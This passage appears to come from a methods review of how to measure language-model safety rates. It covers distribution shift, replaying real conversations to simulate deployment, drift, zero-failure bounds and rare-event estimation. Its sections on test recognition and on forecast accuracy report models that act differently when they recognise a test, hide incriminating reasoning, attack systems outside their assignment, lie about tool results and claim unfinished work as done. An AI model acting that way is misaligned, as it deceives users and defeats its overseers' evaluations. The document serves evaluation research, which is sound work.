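Even with a perfect grader and an agreed rubric, an evaluator would only know how the model answers the kinds of request in the test. Most safety claims are about the requests a model receives in deployment, which may be quite different. A clustered standard error accounts for the uncertainty from sampling prompts from one source, but not for how results would change with a different source.

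### Why more prompts don't close the gap

Let h(x) be the probability that a model answers request x harmfully. A test estimates the average of h over Q, the population its prompts come from, while a claim about deployment concerns the average over P, the requests the model will receive. Kaur argues that finding no harmful answers on prompts from Q puts no limit on the average over P. Suppose the model answers harmfully on every request in a set A and on no others, and A makes up nearly all of P. However many prompts the test has, A can be rare enough in Q for the test to miss it, even though nearly every answer in deployment will be harmful.

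A less extreme example is a model that gives harmful answers only late in long conversations. It would answer a million single-turn prompts safely, but if a tenth of real requests come late in long conversations, up to 10% of its answers in deployment could be harmful. Testing more single-turn prompts can't rule this out. The evaluator also needs an assumption that links the tested prompts to real requests.

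Kaur also compared prompts from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result (0.19 and 0.055). Part of this gap may only reflect the variety of ordinary chat, since real queries on unrelated subjects also have little in common with each other. On two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

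The comparison also covers only ordinary chat. Some users deliberately attack deployed models, and the benchmarks' designers wanted their prompts to resemble those attacks. A benchmark could therefore differ greatly from ordinary chat and still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

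### Reweighting the test results

The simplest linking assumption is that the model has the same harm rate on a given kind of request in the test and in deployment. The evaluator can then correct for a different mix of requests:

H = Σ_g w_g h_g,

where w_g is the share of real requests that are of kind g, and h_g is the harm rate for that kind in the test.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 6% of high-risk requests and 0.2% of ordinary ones. A test with equal numbers of both gives a harm rate of 3.1%. If only 1% of real traffic is high-risk, the rate in deployment is 0.01 × 6% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.26%. The test rate is about twelve times the deployment rate, although the model behaves the same way in both settings.

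Reweighting also changes how much each kind of prompt affects precision. With 1,000 independent prompts of each kind, the standard error of the reweighted rate is 0.14 percentage points, and more than 99% of the variance comes from the ordinary requests. Splitting the same 2,000 prompts into about 100 high-risk and 1,900 ordinary ones would reduce the standard error to 0.10 points. Errors in the weights would change the estimate too. If 2% of traffic were high-risk instead of 1%, the harm rate would be 0.32%.

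Reweighting cannot account for a kind of use that the evaluator never tested, because there is no harm rate to weight. If 5% of traffic is of an untested kind and the rest has a harm rate of 0.26%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 5.2%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem arising during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff observed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring.

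It can also fail when the test includes the right kind of request in the wrong form. A benchmark may ask for malicious code in one blunt sentence, while a real user might ask for it in small pieces after an hour of ordinary programming. Both count as requests for malicious code, but the model may refuse only the blunt one. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer prompts in each, and some may have none.

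### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has users can avoid choosing categories and weights by taking its test prompts from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything up to each sampled message and removing the rest.
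2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for the grader, and use the share of answers it flags in each category as the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly misaligned behaviours, such as lying about a tool's results.

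Even this sample doesn't cover the whole deployment population. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. The method also replaces only one answer, so it can't show how users would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

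The fifth step lets evaluators test the linking assumption instead of just stating it. However, the same judge model grades the simulated and the real answers, so a mistake it makes equally often in both will not show up as a forecasting error. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation predicts how often the judge will label answers harmful, which may differ from the true harm rate.

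### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts selected because earlier models answered them badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. No single conversion factor can correct for this, because the gap varies by type of content. On GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the selected prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for graphic violence.

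The selected prompts can still indicate whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. In 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the selected prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the selected prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7. The simulation is probably better, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

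OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates of misbehaviour across 60 pairs of category and deployment. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

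| Behaviour (per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

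The simulation's largest failure is in the last row, calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a rate 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the real rate tripled.

Before seeing the real rates for GPT-5.4, the team registered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict them better than the previous model's rates did. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. Developers most need to predict these large changes, but they can't use the simulation for those categories alone because nobody knows beforehand which ones will change.

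The simulation beat the selected prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but this is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat the selected prompts (p = 0.13). The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error that had made the selected prompts look worse than they were. They say the final result should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

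### A changed population or an unfaithful test

A forecast can fail because users ask the new model different things, or because the test reproduces deployment badly. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Let r_old be its simulated rate on conversations with GPT-5.2, r_new its simulated rate on its own conversations, and r_real its rate in real use. Then

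r_old / r_real = (r_old / r_new) × (r_new / r_real).

The ratio r_old / r_new isolates the change in population, because both terms come from the same model in the same test environment and only the set of conversations differs. In r_new / r_real, the model and population are the same, so the ratio isolates the effect of the test environment.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 answers in real use, 15 times in simulation on new conversations, and 20 times in simulation on old ones. The unrealistic simulated environment halves the rate, but using older conversations then raises it by a third. Because these errors partly cancel, the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5, and an evaluator who saw only that forecast would think the simulation more realistic than it is.

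In the GPT-5.4 data, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight, and a change in population can't explain most of the error. The team suspects the main cause was generating the simulated answers with different software from the live product, and has since corrected this.

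This is good news for developers, because they can fix their own test software but can't control what users ask. But the result doesn't show that changes in population are generally small, because all four models were successive versions of one product, and the team warns that the results don't apply to a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the result of a command depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses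 and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

A developer can measure the environment error before a release by simulating the model already in use. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them. To forecast changes for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the two models on the same conversations instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic. This cancels any environment error that affects both models equally, but not one that affects only the new model.

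The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that disallowed mental health answers would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called these changes significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories tested, so one of them could easily be due to chance. It also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much. A developer has to keep the old measurement procedure running to check a forecast after release.

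### Drift within one deployment

The population of prompts also changes while a model is in use. Students return to school, a news event prompts new questions, or the company adds a tool. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each misbehaviour and found that the median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the change between models was larger for the quarter of categories that varied most.

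The company also updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so not all of the drift came from users. But the cause hardly matters for a claim about next month's answers. The team suggests using the most recent conversations for future simulations, though older data cover more of the seasonal variation.

An error bar based on a single period leaves out this drift. If a developer grades 700,000 independent answers and finds 60 harmful ones per 100,000, the standard error is only about 5% of the rate. Suppose the underlying rate also varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 20%, independently from week to week. A four-week average then has an additional standard error of 10%. A forecast for the next four weeks must also allow for variation in those weeks, which raises the error from drift to about 14%. A steady trend would make the forecast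 even less accurate. The evaluator can reduce this error by sampling more weeks, but not by grading more answers from the same weeks.

### When a model recognises a test

All these corrections assume that the model treats a test request like a real one. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, even if the wording of the request is perfectly realistic. If a is the share of test requests that the model recognises, the measured harm rate is

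h_test = a × h_recognised + (1 − a) × h_unrecognised,

and for deployment the evaluator usually wants h_unrecognised. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test requests and never misbehaves on those. A measured rate of 0.1% would then mean that it misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a request to be real. Reweighting can't correct this, because the harm rate for the same kind of request differs between the test and deployment.

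To find out how easily models can recognise tests, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

| Measure | Real use | Alignment tests |
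|---|---|---|
| Records classified as tests | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 62–76% |

Simulated deployments came much closer to real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated records as tests, and on the other two measures the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The classification result shows only that the model can recognise tests when asked, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model thinks about this while working or changes its behaviour as a result. But OpenAI has written elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

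Newer models may be more likely to recognise that a simulation is a test, even when it is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own employees. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.

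To check whether test recognition explained the improvement, OpenAI removed all tasks where either model's reasoning showed signs of it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the improvement more credible, but the check only catches recognition that the model puts into words. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, so it may have recognized some of the remaining tests without saying so. OpenAI also warns that employees' coding tasks differ from customers' use, and treats the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

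Recognition of being tested was far more common in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Astra in six artificial environments. It found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

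Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its assignment, and it often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, the exercises overstate the danger in deployment. The institute has not yet established how much this reasoning influences Astra's actions. Evaluators therefore can't assume that recognition always biases results in the same direction, or correct for it with a standard adjustment.

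### What outsiders can do with public chats

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for the WildChat dataset by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats. People who accept such an offer may ask about less sensitive things than other users do. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much less capable.

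Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write a new final answer to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with the models' real rates in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for simulations based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

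In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a harm rate is 2% or 4%. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replayed chats at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations predate that model by more than a year.

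The predictions were worst for behaviours related to tools and long tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. This is again the problem of untested uses, and giving more weight to the few relevant conversations would do little to solve it.

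Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Outsiders may also reach the model through software that lacks the instructions and safeguards ordinary users get.

Public chats give outsiders a common set of realistic requests for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated test of artificial high-stakes scenarios developed at Anthropic, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll's cautious explanation is that common, low-stakes failures largely determine both rankings, though the agreement might also mean that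 ordinary chats reveal how models behave when the stakes are high. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured other OpenAI models. Repeating the test with an older OpenAI judge changed the ranking very little, but that judge could share the bias.

Only the companies can check such predictions against real use. Without releasing any conversations, they could publish what share of their traffic falls into each broad kind of use, and outsiders could use those shares for reweighting. For kinds of use that public data lack, such as long tasks with tools, outsiders would still need new conversations from people who agree to share them.

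## What zero observed failures can show about rare harms

Some harms are serious enough that even one case in 10,000 answers would matter. An evaluation of ordinary size will probably find no such case, and the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), can't help interpret that result. When the observed harm rate p is zero, the standard error is also zero, however large or small the number of trials n. The bootstrap fails too, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap interval is then the single point 0, which excludes every true rate above zero.

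### The exact bound and the rule of three

If the true harm rate is h and the n trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − h)^n. The upper 95% bound, U, is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any failure rate above U would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small rates, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so U is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for trials in which no patient had a particular complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the idea to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

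Kaur applies the bound to a test the size of AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests. A model that answers all 520 safely could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. The lower bound is zero, so the result is also compatible with a model that never fails. Some software reports a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the upper bound to 0.71%.

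*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same bound to false alarms in detecting AI-written text, and calculates that it takes 2,995 clean trials to get the bound below 0.1%. The paper also warns that the number of trials must be fixed in advance. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 0.57% and its developer repeats the 520-prompt test on fresh prompts until one run is clean. Each run has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean run in five is 23%.

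The 95% is not the probability that this model's harm rate is below 0.57%. A Bayesian interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, does give such a probability. But when there are no failures, the bound depends heavily on the prior, which is how plausible the evaluator considered each harm rate before the test. If all rates from 0 to 100% were considered equally plausible, the bound is again 0.57%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it is 0.37%.

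### Related prompts and an imperfect grader

Correlation between prompts makes a clean result more likely at any given harm rate, because the test may miss the few template families that fail. In the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, the families' harm rates follow a beta distribution with mean μ. If ρ is the correlation within families and s = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that a family of m prompts produces no failures is

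P(0) = (1 − μ) × (1 − μs/(s + 1)) × … × (1 − μs/(s + m − 1)).

Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten and ρ is 0.3. With an average harm rate of 0.57%, the probability of seeing no failures in any family is 27%, rather than the 5% expected if all the prompts were independent. That probability falls to 5% at a harm rate of 1.3%, which is the new upper bound. With ρ = 0.1, the bound would be about 0.8%. If the prompts in each family either all failed or all passed, it would be 5.6%, the same as for 52 independent prompts. Dividing 520 by the design effect and applying the rule of three gives 2.1% for ρ = 0.3, which is too high because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of observing no failures.

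The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no observed failures, because every label is the same. The estimate has to come from another source, such as an earlier model that failed more often on the same families. The new model's remaining failures may be more concentrated than the old model's, so it makes sense to report the bound for several values of ρ.

The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader catches only 70% of harmful answers, the bound of 0.57% applies to the rate of flagged answers, and the bound on the true harm rate is 0.57% / 0.70, or about 0.82%. False alarms don't weaken this bound, since they could only have added flags. If the grader might catch as few as 60% of harmful answers, the bound rises to 0.96%. If it catches 70% and flagged answers have the same correlation of 0.3, the bound is about 1.9%, more than three times the original figure. The test puts no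 bound on the rate of any type of harm the grader never detects, or on the rate of harm in kinds of real traffic the test leaves out.

### How far a clean result should move belief

The upper bound shows which harm rates would make a clean result surprising. Kaur also calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate of half that. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the elevated rate after n clean trials are the earlier odds multiplied by

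Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, Λ is 0.073, so the odds that the rate is elevated fall by a factor of about 14. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and a 50% probability before the test falls only to 44%.

| Clean trials needed to | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Hold the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
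| Lower the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Lower the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur derives the required factor from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the test has to lower those odds by a factor of 100. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes more than 92,000 independent prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

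These numbers depend on which two harm rates are compared. Lowering the odds of a rate of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 10 takes 4,602 trials without a failure if the alternative is half that rate, about 2,560 if it is a tenth, and about 23,000 if it is nine tenths. Kaur chose a halving because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size. That is reasonable for checking whether a safeguard has halved the harm rate, but for a release decision, the acceptable rate should depend on how much harm the developer is prepared to tolerate. The calculation also ignores all other rates, so it doesn't show that a test of 520 prompts without a failure is very strong evidence against a harm rate of 5%.

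Kaur's comparison of a clean result with a single failure needs similar care. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, both results favour the acceptable rate, because about five failures would be expected at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable one. The clean result is 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, one failure does count against the model, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result. It raises the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.30.

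The table also assumes independent trials. If 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.3 within families, observing no failures lowers the odds of a 1% harm rate by a factor of only 3.1, compared with 14 if the prompts were independent.

Attempts are especially hard to treat as independent when a human or automated attacker adapts each one to the model's previous answers. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. The extra prompts still help, because a longer campaign should have a better chance of finding a failure. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much for a harm rate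 of 1 in 1,000.

A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough, though. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 7.6, less than one failure of the more discriminating campaign would. These success rates are illustrative. To measure the rate against unsafe models, a developer would have to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports such a result. Repeated campaigns also need different operators or seeds and no shared information. Even then, testers with the same training may overlook the same attacks, so five campaigns could provide less evidence than five independent trials.

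### Estimating rates too low to observe

Zero counts tell us so little partly because each answer is recorded only as harmful or harmless. A model that complies with a harmful request once in 5,000 tries usually gets the same test result as one that never complies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by giving five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. The study first collected one answer per request by greedy decoding, then 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1.

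| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many tries, the judge model's false alarms could explain part of the increase. But the judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers for only 17.9% of the requests, so it must rarely misread that model's refusals. It could still make more mistakes on the other models' answers.

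Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They sampled answers from a less safe version of the same model, in which harmful answers are common, and corrected for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x and q(x) is the probability that the less safe version does, the estimated harm rate for one request is

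ĥ = (1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × harm(x_i),

where harm(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q gives little weight to answers that the original model would hardly ever write.

For example, suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 tries while the less safe version gives it half the time. About 250 of 500 samples from the less safe version will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Adding these weights and dividing by all 500 samples gives 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the original model's correct rate. If the evaluator had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

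Real answers are harder to handle because many different ones are harmful and their weights vary widely, so a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the estimate. The less safe version must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the samples. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a version that produced harmful answers often but otherwise stayed close to the original.

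The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The check is weak at such low rates, because 10,000 direct samples would contain only about one harmful answer. If they contained exactly one, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, where an evaluator would most need the method.

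Even a precise estimate of the harm rate for one prompt doesn't bound the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rephrasing. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests confirmed the general pattern. Within 100 tries, 11% of the original wordings produced a harmful answer from this model, compared with 61% of the rephrasings with the highest estimates.

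The method has so far been tested only on small models that answer a single message without a separate reasoning stage, and it requires access to the model's weights. Wu and Hilton had earlier studied the simpler problem of rare single-token outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Pernice and Aranguri propose an alternative for full answers in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They measure how often a series of models between the less safe version and the original complies, then extrapolate the trend to the original. On one model with 4 billion parameters, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and did better than importance sampling. However, their test measured how well each method identified prompts that would ever produce a harmful answer, which is easier than estimating the rate accurately. The trend they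 extrapolate is also empirical and may not hold for other models.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A deployed model will receive many prompts that no evaluator tried, including some that are much more likely to produce harm. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak technique that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to predict such failures.

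For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour, which can be informative even if no sampled answer does. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that, among the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Since one prompt in n scores above the level where S = 1/n, the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts is

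ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

This means that the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts produces harm with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives a forecast of about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for the riskiest 1 in 10,000, and doing so again gives about 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

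To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous topics. They fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared its forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

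About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this share and the average error refer to the same forecasts, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method has no error bar to indicate such misses. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence as a stand-in for harm. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

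The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the tested prompts and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when these assumptions fail. If the true line bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast will tend to be too low. For example, if 0.32% of prompts are of that kind, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

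They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, so a developer should not treat it as a safe upper limit. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low, perhaps because their prompts, which all came from one generator, were more alike than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make the forecasts accurate, but they warn that this might lower a model's measured risk without making it safer.

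Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case, but without fitting a line. If F(t) is the share of tested prompts with a harm rate of at most t, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. To check this, they randomly split their 7,725 rephrased requests and used 30% to predict the other 70%. The predictions were close, but a random split puts versions of nearly every request on both sides, so this tested new wordings more than new requests. The formula also has the problem of zero counts, because F(t) is 1 above the highest harm rate in the test, which makes the forecast probability zero for any number of new prompts.

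Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolating by approaching the rare event in steps. They studied runaway answers, which go on for thousands of tokens, and needed only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 10% of their prompts led to answers of at least 878 tokens. They then generated variations of those prompts that also passed this length, and found that the longest 10% of the new answers had at least 1,719 tokens. In the next step the threshold was 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the answers from the last round reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives

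0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 answers. Direct sampling would have found only one or two such cases in as many tries.

The method needs a measure of how close an answer is to the failure. Length works well, but comparing two flat refusals may not show which prompt is closer to succeeding, so it is unclear how well the method would work for harmful content. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens derived from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their rates are suitable for comparing models on the same prompts but don't describe deployment. In four comparisons, their average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling, and they limit their accuracy claims to the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

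## Adding the sources together in one error bar

Most of the error bars so far have covered only one or two sources of variation. A claim that generalises over several sources needs a single standard error that covers them all, and researchers in educational testing have worked out how to calculate it. A student's mark in an essay exam depends on the student, the question and the examiner, but older test theory put everything except the student's ability into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972 and Robert Brennan set out in a 2001 textbook, splits that error into variance components. Song, Lee and Jiao used it to compare human and AI examiners of a Chinese language exam in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025).

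In this method, the evaluator first runs a pilot (or G-study) that varies several factors at once, and estimates a variance component for each. The evaluator then uses these components to forecast how precise other designs would be (a D-study).

### Crossed and nested factors

Two factors are crossed if every level of one appears with every level of the other, as when three judges each grade every answer. A factor is nested in another if each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other, as prompts are nested in template families and answers in prompts.

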